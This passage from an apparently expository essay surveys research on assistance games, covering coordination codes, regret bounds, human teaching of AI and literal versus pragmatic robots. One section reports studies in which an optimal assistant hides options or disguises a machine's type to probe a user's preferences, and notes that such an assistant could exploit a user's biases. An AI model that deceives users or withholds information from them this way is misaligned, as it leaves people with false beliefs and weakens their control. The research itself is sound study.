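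The paperclip game has a backwards equilibrium too, in which the human makes two staples to ask for paperclips. These are the average rewards, calculated from the original payoffs:

| Human | Robot | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Teaches with the natural code | Reads the natural code | 69.27 |
| Teaches with the backwards code | Reads the backwards code | 68.28 |
| Acts as an expert | Ignores her and makes 50 of each | 51.50 |
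| Teaches with the natural code | Reads the backwards code | 24.80 |

The backwards code lowers the average reward by only about 1, because nearly all the reward comes from what the robot makes. It matters far more that the human and robot agree on a code than which code they use. The third row isn't an equilibrium, because a robot facing an expert would do better to make 90 of whichever item she made.

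A useful action rules out the ignoring equilibrium only if it provides enough evidence to change what the robot does. In the block game, a block at the side is evidence for the wide shape, but if the prior for that shape is below ⅓, the evidence is too weak to change what the robot builds.

Simulations of evolution show a similar advantage for actions that already have a use. In *Simulating the Real Origins of Communication*, communication emerged only if there was already an action for others to react to or a reaction for others to exploit. Systems that started from an existing reaction were more likely to collapse because the signals were unreliable. In *The evolution of behavioral cues and signaling in displaced communication*, how long agents took to return to the nest and how long they stayed inside at first gave others unintended clues about where the food was. Selection then turned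 these clues into signals. Agents that could use this timing never evolved a separate code based on signal strength, which would have required senders and receivers to change together. Natural selection works differently from a person reasoning about a robot, but in both cases a signal is easier to establish if either the action or the reaction to it already exists.

### Where the first meaning comes from

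The economist Thomas Schelling used the term *focal point* for a solution that people choose because it stands out and they expect others to notice it too. Most people would use the blue button for the blue object without discussing it. Fisac and colleagues think that robots will need to take this tendency into account to work well with people.

A focal point of this kind depends on shared labels. The robot has to see that the button and the object are the same colour, and expect the human to find this significant. Researchers who study *zero-shot coordination*, in which programs have to cooperate with partners they have never met, usually assume that the partners don't share these labels.

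Differences in reward can sometimes help a human and a robot agree on what an action means. *Quasi-Equivalence Discovery for Zero-Shot Emergent Communication* (2021) argues that strangers can communicate the first time they meet if messages take different amounts of effort and some intentions are more common than others. Suppose pressing one button takes 0.1 units of effort and pressing another takes 0.2, and the human wants the first of two objects 70 per cent of the time. If the easier button stands for the more common object, the average effort is 0.13. With the opposite code it is 0.17. Both players can work out which code is better without using colour to match buttons to objects.

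In an assistance game, the obvious focal point is what the human would do if she were working alone. Both players can work this out without prior agreement. The large scoop means strong coffee because someone who wants strong coffee would take it anyway. If the paperclip players start from an expert demonstration and take turns choosing best responses, they reach the natural code and never the backwards one. The four-level method of Lazarski and Fernández Fisac also starts with a human who plans as if she were alone.

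In *Off-Belief Learning* (2021), Hu, Lerer and colleagues built this idea into a training method and tested it on Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards but their own and give each other hints about colour or number. At the first level, the program interprets past moves as if they were random, so a hint that a card is green means only that it is green. It still chooses its own moves on the assumption that later play will be sensible, so it gives useful hints. At the second level, it interprets past moves as coming from a first-level player, and so on. Hu and colleagues prove that each starting policy leads to a single result, so separately trained copies should interpret moves the same way.

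In an assistance game, the same procedure gives meaning to useful actions but not to mere signals. A first-level robot treats the human's actions as random, so it learns nothing about θ. A first-level human knows this, so she acts as an expert. A second-level robot therefore infers from the large scoop that she wants strong coffee, and a second-level human can start to teach. With the buttons, the first-level human has no reason to prefer one to the other, so she presses at random and the second-level robot learns nothing. Further levels don't change this, so the buttons' meaning has to come from outside the procedure.

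People also use conventions that are hard to derive from ordinary play. In *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI*, Fukushima and Puphal (2026) compared 425 human games of Hanabi with games played by these programs. For each card played, they calculated the chance that it would fail, given only the hints and the cards the player could see. They then subtracted the actual failure rate. If players fail less often than predicted, they are probably getting more from the hints than their literal content, although a partner who tends to hint at playable cards would have the same effect.

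The difference was 1.6 percentage points for first-level programs, 21.7 for fifth-level programs and 26.2 for people. Much of the human advantage came from hints that pointed to a card other than the one they described. After these colour hints, people beat the literal prediction by 61 points and fifth-level programs beat it by only 14. The players weren't typical of people in general, because they came from an online community that publishes and teaches its conventions. They also scored lower than the fifth-level programs, averaging 18.5 against 24.2. But a robot that had built its code from literal hints would still have missed some of what these people meant.

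A designer can't solve the problem by removing conventions either. *Symmetry-Breaking Augmentations for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2024) points out that programs designed to avoid specialised conventions fail with partners who use them. Players also still need some way to choose when nothing distinguishes the options. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2026) uses a game in which two programs have to pick the same card out of five. One pair trained together may learn always to pick green and another always to pick purple, so partners from different pairs fail. An existing method called other-play prevents such habits by showing each program a differently relabelled version of the game, but it doesn't determine which card they should pick.

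Benintendi and colleagues let each program see what its partner is attending to, much as people follow one another's gaze. This improved the scores of separately trained partners in the card game and two other games, including a cooking task in which only one partner knew the recipe. The cooking task is close to an assistance game, but the training included an extra objective, to attend to the objects the partner would attend to next, so the result doesn't show that a shared reward is enough. The partners were also programs trained by the same method, and a robot can't read a person's attention as directly.

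### Learning a code over many rounds

Two players without a focal point may still be able to learn a code by trial and error. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues study this in an assistance game of T rounds. In each round the human sees a goal θ, which may differ from the last one, and chooses an action. The assistant sees her action but not the goal, and chooses a response. Both then see the reward, a number between 0 and 1.

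They measure success by *assistance regret*. Suppose that after the last round, somebody who knew all the goals picked the single pair of policies that would have earned the most. For a share α between 0 and 1, the regret is

α × (total reward of that best pair) − (total reward the players actually earned).

If regret grows more slowly than T, the shortfall per round shrinks towards zero, so in the long run the players earn at least a fraction α of what the best pair would have earned.

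The first obstacle is the number of policy pairs. With ten goals, three human actions and four responses, there are 3¹⁰ × 4³, or nearly 3.8 million. To avoid searching them all, Ananthakrishnan and colleagues treat the assistant's policy as a menu that pairs each human action with one response. The human picks the pair that best serves her goal. Adding a pair helps less when the menu is already good. Functions with such diminishing returns are called *submodular*, and efficient methods can find a menu worth at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent, as much as the best one.

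A simple case shows where this number comes from. Suppose a robot can cook a hundred dishes but has only k buttons, and we want to satisfy as many wishes as possible. If we always add the dish that satisfies the most remaining wishes, each choice closes at least 1/k of the remaining gap between our menu and the best possible one. After k choices, the gap is at most (1 − 1/k)ᵏ of its original size, which is never more than 1/e, or about 37 per cent.

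Choosing the dishes is a version of the *maximum coverage* problem, which Ananthakrishnan and colleagues use to prove the 63 per cent limit on efficient algorithms. The limit applies even if one planner controls both players and the human's actions are pure signals. So in the worst case, the missing 37 per cent is lost because the algorithm has to run quickly, and better coordination wouldn't recover it. In a small game, a computer can check every pair.

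The other obstacle is that the two players learn separately. The human knows the past goals, so she can run the planner's algorithm herself. It produces a policy for each player, and she follows hers, but the assistant doesn't know its own. Instead, the assistant runs a separate learning process for each human action to learn what works when she presses that button, and updates it with the rewards it sees.

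The two-button game shows why the human and robot shouldn't both adapt in the same way. If they start with different codes and both switch after each failure, their codes will differ in every round. If only the robot switches, they agree after one failure.

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues turn this into a general bound. The total regret is at most the planner's own regret, plus the assistant's losses while adapting to each change in the human's policy, plus a small allowance for bad luck. The human should therefore change policy rarely, and the assistant should adapt quickly. It makes sense for the human to have the stable role because she knows the goals, while the assistant learns only how well its response worked. Their algorithm for the human makes on the order of √T policy changes, ignoring logarithms, and the regret then grows as T^(3/4).

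If the players share a code before they start, the regret grows only as √T, again ignoring logarithms, and no algorithm can make it grow more slowly. Ignoring constants, which can be large, the shortfall per round after 10,000 rounds would be 1 per cent at this rate, compared with 10 per cent at the rate without a shared code.

The shared code lets the human spell out a new policy for the assistant instead of leaving it to experiment. With two human actions and four responses, there are sixteen possible policies, so a sequence of four actions is enough to specify one. But the assistant also has to know that a message has begun. Scott-Phillips, Kirby and Ritchie studied this problem in people in *Signalling signalhood and the emergence of communication*, using a game that sets aside no behaviour in advance for communication. As Scott-Phillips explains in *The Psychologist*, someone who tilts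 a coffee cup to ask for more has to do it in a way that shows the tilt is a request.

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues solve the problem with a random sequence of actions that both players know. For 10,000 rounds and two actions, the sequence is 27 actions long, and the probability that it ever occurs by accident is at most one in 10,000. Each change of policy therefore takes 31 rounds in which the human ignores her current goal and only sends a message. She gives up reward now so that the assistant will do better later. But this version assumes the players already share a dictionary, and nobody knows whether they could reach the faster rate without one.

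### What the players need for this to work

Here the robot sees the reward, unlike in the basic assistance game, and this makes a code much easier to learn. In the two-button game, the robot can tell from a single reward whether it read the button correctly. If it couldn't see rewards, a robot that had learned the crossed code could keep bringing the wrong object until the human changed her code or corrected it some other way.

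The guarantee also requires the goals to be fixed before play begins. Suppose there are three goals and only two human actions, and an opponent chooses each goal after seeing the history of play. The opponent can hold the players to an average of ½, while the best fixed pair of policies would have earned at least ⅔, so regret grows by at least ⅙ per round. The players choose their policies separately, and the opponent can exploit any doubt about whether those policies match. Real people may also change what they ask for after seeing what a robot does well or badly, and the guarantee doesn't cover that, even though they aren't trying to defeat the robot.

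The two halves of the result have different implications for the claim that a shared reward produces teaching and learning. The robot's half follows from pursuing the reward, because the robot needs to know only its own possible actions and the rewards it receives, and any algorithm that adapts well enough will work. With ten buttons and ten equally common objects, guessing succeeds only 10 per cent of the time, so a team that succeeds 63 per cent of the time must have developed a working code.

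The human, by contrast, has to follow a prescribed algorithm. She records her past goals, computes a policy from them and keeps to it, without considering how the assistant has been responding. A person trying to earn the most reward in each round might change her code whenever the assistant failed, and the guarantee would no longer apply. The theorems therefore show that a suitable human and an adaptive assistant can develop a code without agreeing on one first, but not that a person who shares the robot's reward will behave like that human.

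## When the human is uncertain too

In the basic game, the human knows what she wants, sees the whole state of the world, and can work out what the robot believes about her goal. If she lacks any of this knowledge, she may have questions of her own, and the robot may have something to teach her.

### When she can't see what the robot believes

Someone who borrows a neighbour's robot doesn't know how it learns or what it has already seen, so she can't work out its belief. She might explain where the coffee is to a robot that has already found it, or leave out a step it has never seen. The teachers who took turns in Mirenzi and Admoni's simulations wasted rounds in the same way.

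She can avoid this by asking the robot what it knows before she chooses a lesson. The rule for when to ask is the same as for the robot's own questions.

Osborn Popp and Gureckis (2020), in *Ask or Tell*, tested how closely people follow this rule. Their participants taught a simulated student to stack a red, a blue and a green block into a given tower. The participants couldn't see the student's blocks, but they saw two possible starting arrangements and knew both were equally likely. They could ask a question, such as whether the red block was on the table, tell the student to move a block, or end the round. They lost one point for each question or legal move, and two for an impossible move, such as moving a block with another on top of it. They earned ten points for the right tower and lost ten for a wrong one.

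Suppose the goal is red on blue on green. In one possible start, red is on green and blue is on the table. In the other, red is on blue and green is on the table. From either start, the teacher can put red on the table, then blue on green, then red on blue. She scores 7 without asking a question, and asking one would reduce her score to 6.

Now suppose the other possible start is green on red, with blue on the table. The same three instructions score 7 from the first start but −15 from this one, because two of the moves are impossible and the student ends up with the wrong tower. Their average score is −4, while asking whether red is on green guarantees a score of 6.

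Osborn Popp and Gureckis used a planning algorithm called POMCP to choose five rounds in which the algorithm asked a question first and five in which it gave an instruction first. The algorithm treats the student's arrangement as the hidden state of a POMDP and simulates many possible sequences of questions and instructions before each action. The 50 people in the main experiment asked first 82.6 per cent of the time, and their average score was lower than the algorithm's in all ten rounds.

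Another 53 people taught less reliable students. When the student ignored one instruction in five, people kept asking questions throughout the round. When the student gave a false answer to one question in five, people asked more questions at the start and often used a second question to check the first answer. They sometimes asked about a starting arrangement they had already seen, though the answer couldn't help them because this student followed every instruction exactly.

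People ask more when they are less certain, as the value of information predicts, but they also ask when the answer is useless. Osborn Popp and Gureckis suggest that people like to find out what a partner knows before giving instructions, perhaps because they dislike uncertainty in general. Asking may also save people the trouble of finding instructions that work from either start. The scoring doesn't count that effort, so some of the extra questions may have been more sensible than they look.

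A human who is uncertain in this way still has a reason to teach, and she gains a reason to ask questions. But the points on offer don't explain all of the participants' questions, so a robot that assumed its owner asked only worthwhile questions would infer too much from them. The experiment is also only indirect evidence about assistance games, because the student's hidden state was an arrangement of blocks, not a belief about what the teacher wanted.

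A teacher may also see different things from the learner. In *Show or Tell?* (2020), Sumers, Ho and Griffiths paired learners in an object-collecting game with teachers who watched them play. Some of the teachers couldn't see the objects' shapes and colours. Teachers used either chat or demonstration, and demonstration lost less of its effectiveness when teacher and learner saw different things.

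### When the robot has something to tell her

A software assistant often knows things that its user doesn't, for example when it searches the web and returns only a summary. Emmons and colleagues model this by giving each player its own observations, so either player may know something about the state that the other doesn't. The imaginary coordinator's shortcut no longer works, and finding the optimal pair of policies is as hard as solving decentralised POMDPs in general.

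In this model, a shared reward can make the robot teach. In one example, an assistant installs a program on a remote machine where logging is off, and the installation succeeds half the time. The human decides whether to run an experiment, which is worth 1 if the program is there and −2 if it isn't. If she can't tell whether it's there, running the experiment is worth −0.5 on average, so she does nothing and earns 0. If the assistant turns logging on first, she runs the experiment only when the installation has succeeded, and earns 0.5 on average. The optimal assistant therefore turns logging on and lets her see its failures, even though it gets no separate reward for openness.

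But sometimes the optimal assistant shows the human less than it could. Emmons and colleagues say that an action *interferes with observations* if another action would have the same effect on the world and earn the same immediate reward, but give the human a more informative view. One view is more informative than a second if somebody could produce the second from the first without knowing the true state, as one can shorten a list using only the list.

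Suppose the human asks which versions of CUDA, a program for computing on graphics processors, she can install. Three are available, but only one works with her other software, and the assistant knows which. It can't send her a message, but it can remove versions from the list. If it removes nothing, she has to guess and earns a reward of 1 a third of the time. If it removes the two that won't work, she always earns 1. The paper's example has ten versions, and Emmons and colleagues prove that every optimal pair of policies in it requires the assistant to interfere, even though the human takes the list at face value.

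This doesn't contradict the rule that the value of information is never negative, because she can learn from the assistant's policy as well as from the list. If she knows that it removes exactly the versions that won't work, she can learn from the short list which versions will work, which she couldn't learn from the full one. Emmons and colleagues therefore also define interference for whole policies, and prove that there is always an optimal pair of policies in which the assistant's doesn't interfere in this sense. They also prove that the assistant needs no interfering actions if it knows nothing that the human doesn't, or if it can send her unlimited messages without penalty.

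### A false display as a question

An assistant may also interfere to find out what the human wants. In another example, the human chooses between two machines in a computing cluster. She cares a great deal whether a machine is built around graphics processors (GPUs) or ordinary processors (CPUs), and slightly whether a CPU is made by Intel or AMD. The assistant knows neither preference. It watches her choose, and later it has to pick a GPU or a CPU machine for her. That pick earns 10 if it is the kind she prefers and 0 if it isn't.

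Today both machines happen to be CPU machines, one of each brand, and she earns 1 if she gets the brand she prefers. The assistant can make one of them look like a GPU machine. If all her possible preferences are equally likely, the payoffs in the paper give these averages:

| What the players do | Reward today | Reward later | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| She sees the true machines and picks her favourite brand | 1 | 5 | 6 |
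| The assistant disguises one machine, and she picks the kind she prefers | 0.5 | 10 | 10.5 |
| She sees the true machines but uses her choice as a code for "GPU" or "CPU" | 0.5 | 10 | 10.5 |
| She picks her favourite brand and states her preference in a message | 1 | 10 | 11 |

If she picks her favourite brand, the assistant learns nothing about GPUs and has to guess later. If the assistant disguises a machine, her choice reveals the preference that matters, but she gets the right brand only half the time. A human who uses a code to teach the assistant gives up the same 0.5, as in the paperclip game.

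A short-sighted human, who always picks whatever earns the most now, won't use a code. Emmons and colleagues prove that in every optimal pair for this game, either the human departs from this behaviour or the assistant interferes. The assistant asks its question by disguising a machine. Letting the assistant send her messages makes no difference, because she can still answer only by choosing a machine.

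If the human can state her preferences, the assistant no longer has a motive to interfere, because she can inform it without giving up the brand she likes. Once she has told it that she prefers GPUs, disguising a machine loses 0.5 and reveals nothing new. Emmons and colleagues prove more generally that, with free communication in both directions, some optimal pair of policies has a short-sighted human and an assistant that never interferes.

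The theorem leaves open whether she would use the channel. A message doesn't affect today's reward, so a short-sighted human can send a true one but has no reason to prefer it to a false one. If writing it took any effort, she wouldn't write it, and the assistant would again do better by disguising a machine. She has to care at least a little about what the assistant does later to have a reason to use the channel.

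Emmons and colleagues avoid the word "deception" because a human who knows the assistant's policy can still assign accurate probabilities to states of the world. She would know that an apparent GPU machine might be a disguised CPU machine. An ordinary user who didn't know the policy would have a false belief and would find it hard to distinguish this assistant from one that misled her for some other purpose. Emmons and colleagues suggest that designers could make interference visible and let users override it.

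### Hiding things from someone who makes mistakes

An assistant may also withhold information to help the human choose more reliably. Suppose she must choose between two options for a computer command. The better option is worth 1 or 7, with equal probability, and the worse one is worth 0. The assistant can show her the full manual, which gives the exact values, or a summary that identifies the better option but not how much better it is. After reading the summary, she expects the better option to be worth 4.

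If she is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1, she earns 3.86 on average with the manual and 3.93 with the summary. With the manual, she picks the wrong option 27 per cent of the time when only 1 is at stake. With the summary, she always thinks 4 is at stake, so she is wrong less than 2 per cent of the time. At β = 0.1, she earns more with the manual, 2.60 against 2.39.

The calculation uses the Boltzmann assumption that people make more mistakes when less is at stake. It doesn't include the document's length, although Emmons and colleagues explain the example by saying that people are more likely to misread a long document. The calculation therefore supports hiding information only from people whose mistakes follow the Boltzmann assumption.

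How much the assistant should hide also depends on what each player knows. Emmons and colleagues simulated a choice among five products, each worth the sum of two random numbers between 0 and 1. The human sees one number for each product, and the assistant sees the other number for some of them. The assistant can hide products, and the human chooses among the rest using the numbers she sees.

Suppose the assistant knows two of its numbers. If she always picks the highest number she can see, the average reward is 1.33 when the assistant hides nothing, 1.35 when it hides the least promising product, and 1.21 when it hides all but one. If she picks at random, the average is only 1.00 when the assistant hides nothing, so it does best to leave her a single product, effectively making the choice itself.

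When the state is hidden, teaching and asking still arise without being programmed, but now both the human and the robot may have reasons to teach or ask. But a shared reward doesn't guarantee that the robot will show the human everything it can.

### When she doesn't know what she likes

Someone who has never tried a dish can't tell a robot whether she likes it. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* studies a simple version of this situation. In a *multi-armed bandit*, a player repeatedly chooses among several options, called arms after the levers of slot machines, and has to learn their average payoffs by trying them. In the assistive version, the human suggests an arm in each round, the robot pulls that arm or a different one, and only the human sees the reward. At the start, neither player knows θ, which here stands for the arms' payoffs.

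If the human already knew the payoffs and usually suggested the best arm, the robot could pull the arm she had suggested most often. The team's total loss would then stay below a fixed limit however long they played. When the human is still learning, the same strategy can leave the robot pulling the wrong arm forever.

For example, suppose the human knows that an old arm gives a reward of 1 half the time, but doesn't know that a new arm does so four times in five. She tries the new arm first and then suggests whichever arm has the better record. One time in five, the first pull gives nothing and she goes back to the old arm. The robot follows her most frequent suggestion, or her latest one if there is a tie, so it pulls the old arm from then on. They get 0.3 less per round on average than they would from the new arm, and they never find out because neither of them tries it again.

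A robot that knows the human is learning can still pull the new arm at longer and longer intervals, so her estimates become accurate. If she suggests the arm with the best record more often than any other, the team eventually chooses the best arm almost every time.

The robot therefore has to gather information differently. In one variant of the game, the robot can either pull an arm itself or let the human pull one. The trained robot first tried the arms about equally often so that the human could learn what they were worth. It then watched her choose, and finally pulled the arm she seemed to prefer. With a human who already knew the payoffs, it skipped the first stage. Asking a learner for her preference at the start would be useless because she doesn't have one yet.

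The human can teach by passing on what she has just experienced. Suppose the rewards are 0 or 1, and she suggests the last arm again if it gave a 1 and a different arm if it gave a 0. This strategy, called win-stay-lose-shift, works poorly for somebody playing alone, who keeps abandoning good arms after a single loss. But each suggestion shows the robot what the last reward was, so the robot can learn everything she has learned and choose as well as the best solo player could.

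In simulations with four arms and 50 rounds, a robot trained to help this human earned 3.5 less than a player who always pulled the best arm. The best strategy without a robot earned 3.2 less. The simulations also included other kinds of learner, with these changes in total reward compared with having no robot:

| How the human makes suggestions | Robot knows how she learns | Robot thinks she already knows the payoffs |
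|---|---|---|
| Win-stay-lose-shift | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Best record so far, with some random choices | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Noisy rule intended to resemble human choices | +2.43 | +1.28 |
| Each arm as often as she thinks it is the best | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Nearly optimal learning | −0.71 | −1.50 |

The nearly optimal learner did slightly worse with a robot that modelled her correctly, but only because the training was imperfect. The robot could have avoided doing any harm by copying her suggestions.

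A robot can help only if the human's suggestions contain enough information about which arm is best. To choose the wrong arm at most a fraction f of the time, the robot needs at least (1 − f) · log₂N − 1 bits from those suggestions, where N is the number of arms. With four arms and an error rate of 10%, that is 0.8 bits. In the simulations, learners whose first five suggestions contained more information also tended to lose less reward when working with a robot (the correlation was −0.82).

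The simulated humans follow fixed rules, so the simulations can't show that a human who is still learning would choose to communicate. She does have a reason to, because the robot decides which arm to pull, and her suggestion matters only for what the robot learns from it. When her own choices determine which arm is pulled, teaching is less attractive, because switching arms to report a loss may mean giving up a good arm.

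Lawrence Chan, the lead author, later reviewed the work and still thought it was important to model people as learners. He thinks the main contribution is the proof that a human and robot can get permanently stuck. But he worries that the setting is too simple to be interesting, and thinks a small application to real human data would have made the paper much stronger. He also points out that training the robot with a general-purpose algorithm avoided the question of how to build a model of human learning into a practical system.

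So the claim holds in a weaker form when the human doesn't know her own preferences. She can still have a reason to teach, and the robot a reason to learn, but the robot may first have to help her find out what she likes. It also needs a reasonable model of how she learns, which it can't get from the shared reward.

### When the robot doesn't know how she goes wrong

Biases can also affect people's choices without their noticing. *Risk-Averse Biased Human Policies in Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit Settings* (Koller, Patten and Vincze, 2021) extends the bandit to people who avoid risk as described by cumulative prospect theory, a psychological model of how people weigh uncertain gains and losses. In this version, rewards are observable, and the robot uses its knowledge of the person's risk aversion to correct for it.

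It isn't always clear that a robot should maximise a person's average payoff. Suppose she prefers a guaranteed 5 to an even chance of 0 or 12. The robot would take the gamble, because its average payoff is 6. If her caution is a mistake, this helps her, but if she really values certainty, the robot is overriding her preference.

*Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (De Peuter and Kaski, 2022) cites a 2018 result by Armstrong and Mindermann that an observer can't always identify both a person's goals and her biases from her behaviour. The paper's assistant starts with a set of possible rewards and a set of possible biases, and learns about both during a single task. It recommends actions, but the human decides what to do.

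In one simulation, a person plans a day trip by choosing from 100 places. About half of the simulated people refuse to consider adding any place more than 500 metres from their current route. Suppose the assistant recommends a museum two kilometres from a person's route. The assistant assigns a 50% probability to her liking museums and, independently, a 50% probability to her having this bias. It assumes that she accepts any museum she likes unless the bias stops her.

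If she refuses, the probability that she likes museums falls to one third, and the probability that she has the bias rises to two thirds. A robot that ignored the bias would conclude that she didn't like museums, but an assistant that accounts for it can recommend another museum near her route. If she accepts, the assistant knows that she likes museums and that she refused the first one because of its distance. Advice can therefore work as a question, and De Peuter and Kaski's planning algorithm values it for what her response will reveal as well as for its immediate effect.

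Across 75 simulated trips, people with this assistant did better from the eighteenth interaction onwards than people who had no help and people whose robot made decisions for them without giving advice. From about the eleventh, the assistant also beat versions that assumed everybody or nobody had the bias. An assistant that could also change the trip directly did better still, but the person couldn't stop it from making bad changes. In another task, people managed an inventory while overestimating or underestimating demand. Alone, they earned 123.7 on average, and with advice they earned 185.5. When a robot watched for ten steps, inferred the reward and took over, they earned 165.6. A robot that took over knowing the true reward earned 187.6.

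De Peuter and Kaski attribute much of the benefit of advice in the trip task to the human's ability to ignore bad advice. A robot that acts for her, instead of advising her, carries out its mistakes. The simulated people followed the same general model of behaviour that the assistant used, so the experiments didn't test what happens when that model is wrong. De Peuter and Kaski also warn that an assistant with an accurate model of the human's biases could exploit them to weaken her control.

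This work supports only the claim that the robot will ask questions. The model fixes in advance how the human responds to advice, so it can't show whether she would choose to teach, and she can't mention a bias she doesn't know she has. The shared reward still gives the robot a reason to investigate her biases. But if a bias and a preference would always lead her to act the same way, the robot can't learn which reward it is supposed to share.

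## Whether people teach robots, and the cost of assuming that they do

A pragmatic robot expects people to teach it, which helps only if they do. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues predicted that experienced users would teach, even at some loss of immediate reward, but their experiments involved no people. Other experiments, with human participants, have tested parts of this prediction.

### When the experimenter asks for a lesson

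Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016), in *Showing versus Doing*, compared people doing a task with people showing somebody else how to do it. Both groups moved a marker around a grid. In the first experiment, one of three squares held a reward, and the 59 participants knew which one. One group earned a bonus for reaching it. The other group was told, "Show your partner that the reward is at location X", and their bonus depended on how well the partner did after seeing their moves.

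Stopping on the right square reveals the goal whatever the route, but the second group still more often took a route that pointed clearly to one goal. For the two goals where the model predicted a difference, the second group averaged 1.82 such routes in three trials, compared with 1.05 in the first group.

The second experiment was closer to an assistance game. White squares were worth nothing, and a yellow square earned 10 points and ended the round. Orange, purple and blue squares could each be safe (0 points) or dangerous (−2 points), so there were eight possible goals. All 58 participants knew which colours were safe and earned two cents a point. Half also expected to earn any points a partner won on a different grid after watching them.

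People without a partner took short routes to the yellow square. People with a partner made detours through several safe colours, stayed on safe coloured squares when white ones were available, and went back and forth across the border between two safe colours. They revisited squares 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 times for people without a partner. A model of teaching fitted their paths better than a model of somebody doing the task with many random errors, so they weren't just moving more randomly.

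A standard IRL program, which makes no allowance for teaching, recovered the colours' values more accurately from the detours than from the short routes. Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2020), in *Communication in Action*, showed all 464 paths to other people and asked which colours were safe. The odds of a correct answer were about 1.5 times as high when the path came from somebody who was teaching. An increase of that size would raise an observer's accuracy from 80 per cent to about 86 per cent.

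The payoffs resemble those of an apprenticeship game, since the demonstrator expected to earn points from both phases. But the experimenters also told her to show her partner the safe colours, so we can't tell whether she taught because of the shared payoff or because they asked her to. She also lost no points by detouring over safe squares to teach, and the two groups scored about the same on the grid. She gave up only the time and effort of a few extra moves. The experiment shows that people know how to teach through their actions, which the forecast requires, but not that they would give up reward to do it.

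### When nobody asks for a lesson

Better evidence of spontaneous teaching comes from the *ultimatum game*, a bargaining game in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the split. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023), in *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, had 213 people respond to 24 offers of between $1 and $6 out of $10. They told about half of the participants that their answers would train an AI they would meet in a later session, but did not say what the training would involve.

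Compared with the control group, these people rejected more offers of $3 or less and accepted higher offers about as often. The experimenters paid 5 per cent of the earnings from one randomly chosen round, so turning down $3 reduced a person's expected bonus by only about 0.6 cents. In the later session they would pay 15 per cent. If that session also paid for one random round, a rejection was worthwhile as long as it raised the average offer there by about 4 cents.

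People gave up a little reward to influence what a learner would do later, without being asked to teach, which fits the theory well. But people in a second experiment did the same when only others would face the AI, so their own future earnings can't be the whole explanation. Future reward alone also can't explain why, in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024), people who had trained an AI kept rejecting unfair offers in a later session, even though the experimenters told them that their answers would no longer train anything.

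In *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2025) reversed the incentive. Some participants learned that the AI would later respond to their own proposals. Accepting low offers would earn them more now and train the AI to let them keep more later, but they still rejected unfair offers.

This could mean that people weren't maximising reward, or that fairness was part of the reward they were maximising. An assistance game allows either, because θ can include a dislike of unfair splits. But if θ can include anything, no behaviour counts against the forecast. At least in the 2023 study, people also saw a picture of a webcam to remind them that the AI was learning, and some may have behaved more fairly because they felt watched.

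Users also teach recommendation systems outside research studies. *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, by Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), studies people who change their behaviour to influence what a platform will show them. CloudResearch's account of the research, *How Users Strategize to Influence Recommendation Algorithms*, gives the example of a listener who skips a song she likes so that the service won't fill her recommendations with similar ones. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?*, by Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata (2025), describes grassroots movements in which users encourage one another to interact with content to influence their recommendations.

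The listener gives up a song now for better songs later, which is the exchange the theory describes. She only has to care what the platform will play next; she doesn't have to share a reward with it. She may even have more reason to steer a system whose aims differ from hers. This supports the prediction that people will teach, but it doesn't show that a shared reward makes them do it. A literal learner would also wrongly conclude from her behaviour that she disliked the song.

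Other people neither teach nor perform the task well. In *How Much Progress Did I Make?*, Yu, Fang and colleagues (2024) collected demonstrations from 40 non-experts who operated a robot in a public space to add toppings to ice cream. The demonstrations followed several strategies and were often inefficient, partly because people made mistakes with the controls and partly because they were exploring. A literal robot would interpret this exploration as a poor attempt to reach the goal, and a pragmatic one might interpret it as a hint.

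People do adapt to machines that learn, sometimes without being asked and to their own disadvantage. But none of these studies shows that people who just want a robot's help with a job will teach it when teaching is worthwhile and stop when it isn't.

### What a wrong assumption costs

Since a designer can't be sure how people will behave, Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, ask which assumption is safer. They pair two kinds of human with two kinds of robot. The human either acts as an expert or teaches, and the robot is either literal or pragmatic. (They call the pragmatic robot "pedagogic" too.)

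Write U(human, robot) for the payoff that the two players share. It can be the reward they earn or the accuracy of the robot's guess about the goal. Milli and Dragan prove that in any game with a common payoff,

U(teacher, pragmatic) ≥ U(teacher, literal) ≥ U(expert, literal) ≥ U(expert, pragmatic).

The proof follows from the definitions of the players. The pragmatic robot is the best response to a teacher, so a teacher does at least as well with it as with the literal robot. By definition, a teacher does at least as well with the literal robot as an expert does, which gives the second inequality. The literal robot is the best response to an expert, so an expert does at least as well with it as with the pragmatic robot. The teacher doesn't have to teach as well as possible, as long as her attempts to teach don't make things worse.

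The robot makes a wrong assumption about the human in two of these pairs: the literal robot with a teacher, and the pragmatic robot with an expert. The pragmatic robot with an expert always comes last or ties for last.

The block game provides an example. Suppose again that the human wants the wide shape 20 per cent of the time, and the robot knows this. With the pair of an expert and a pragmatic robot added, the average rewards are:

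| | Literal robot | Pragmatic robot |
|---|---|---|
| Expert human | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| Pedagogic human | 1.6 | 2.0 |

The literal robot, as before, always completes the tall shape. The pragmatic robot earns only 1.2 with an expert because it treats any block at the side as a request for the wide shape. An expert who wants the wide shape puts her block there, and the team earns 2. But an expert who wants the tall shape also starts there half the time. The robot then builds the wrong shape, so the team earns 1 on average. The overall average is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.2.

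The theorem shows that the literal robot has the better worst case. It doesn't show that wrongly assuming an expert always loses less than wrongly assuming a teacher, because the two mismatched pairs involve different humans. The designer can choose the robot but not the human, so she needs to know how much each robot loses with the same human. In the block game, this depends on how often people want the wide shape:

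| How often people want wide | Loss if a pragmatic robot meets an expert | Loss if a literal robot meets a teacher | Share of teachers above which the pragmatic robot earns more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.97 | 0.02 | 98% |
| 20% | 0.40 | 0.40 | 50% |
| 30% | 0.10 | 0.60 | 14% |

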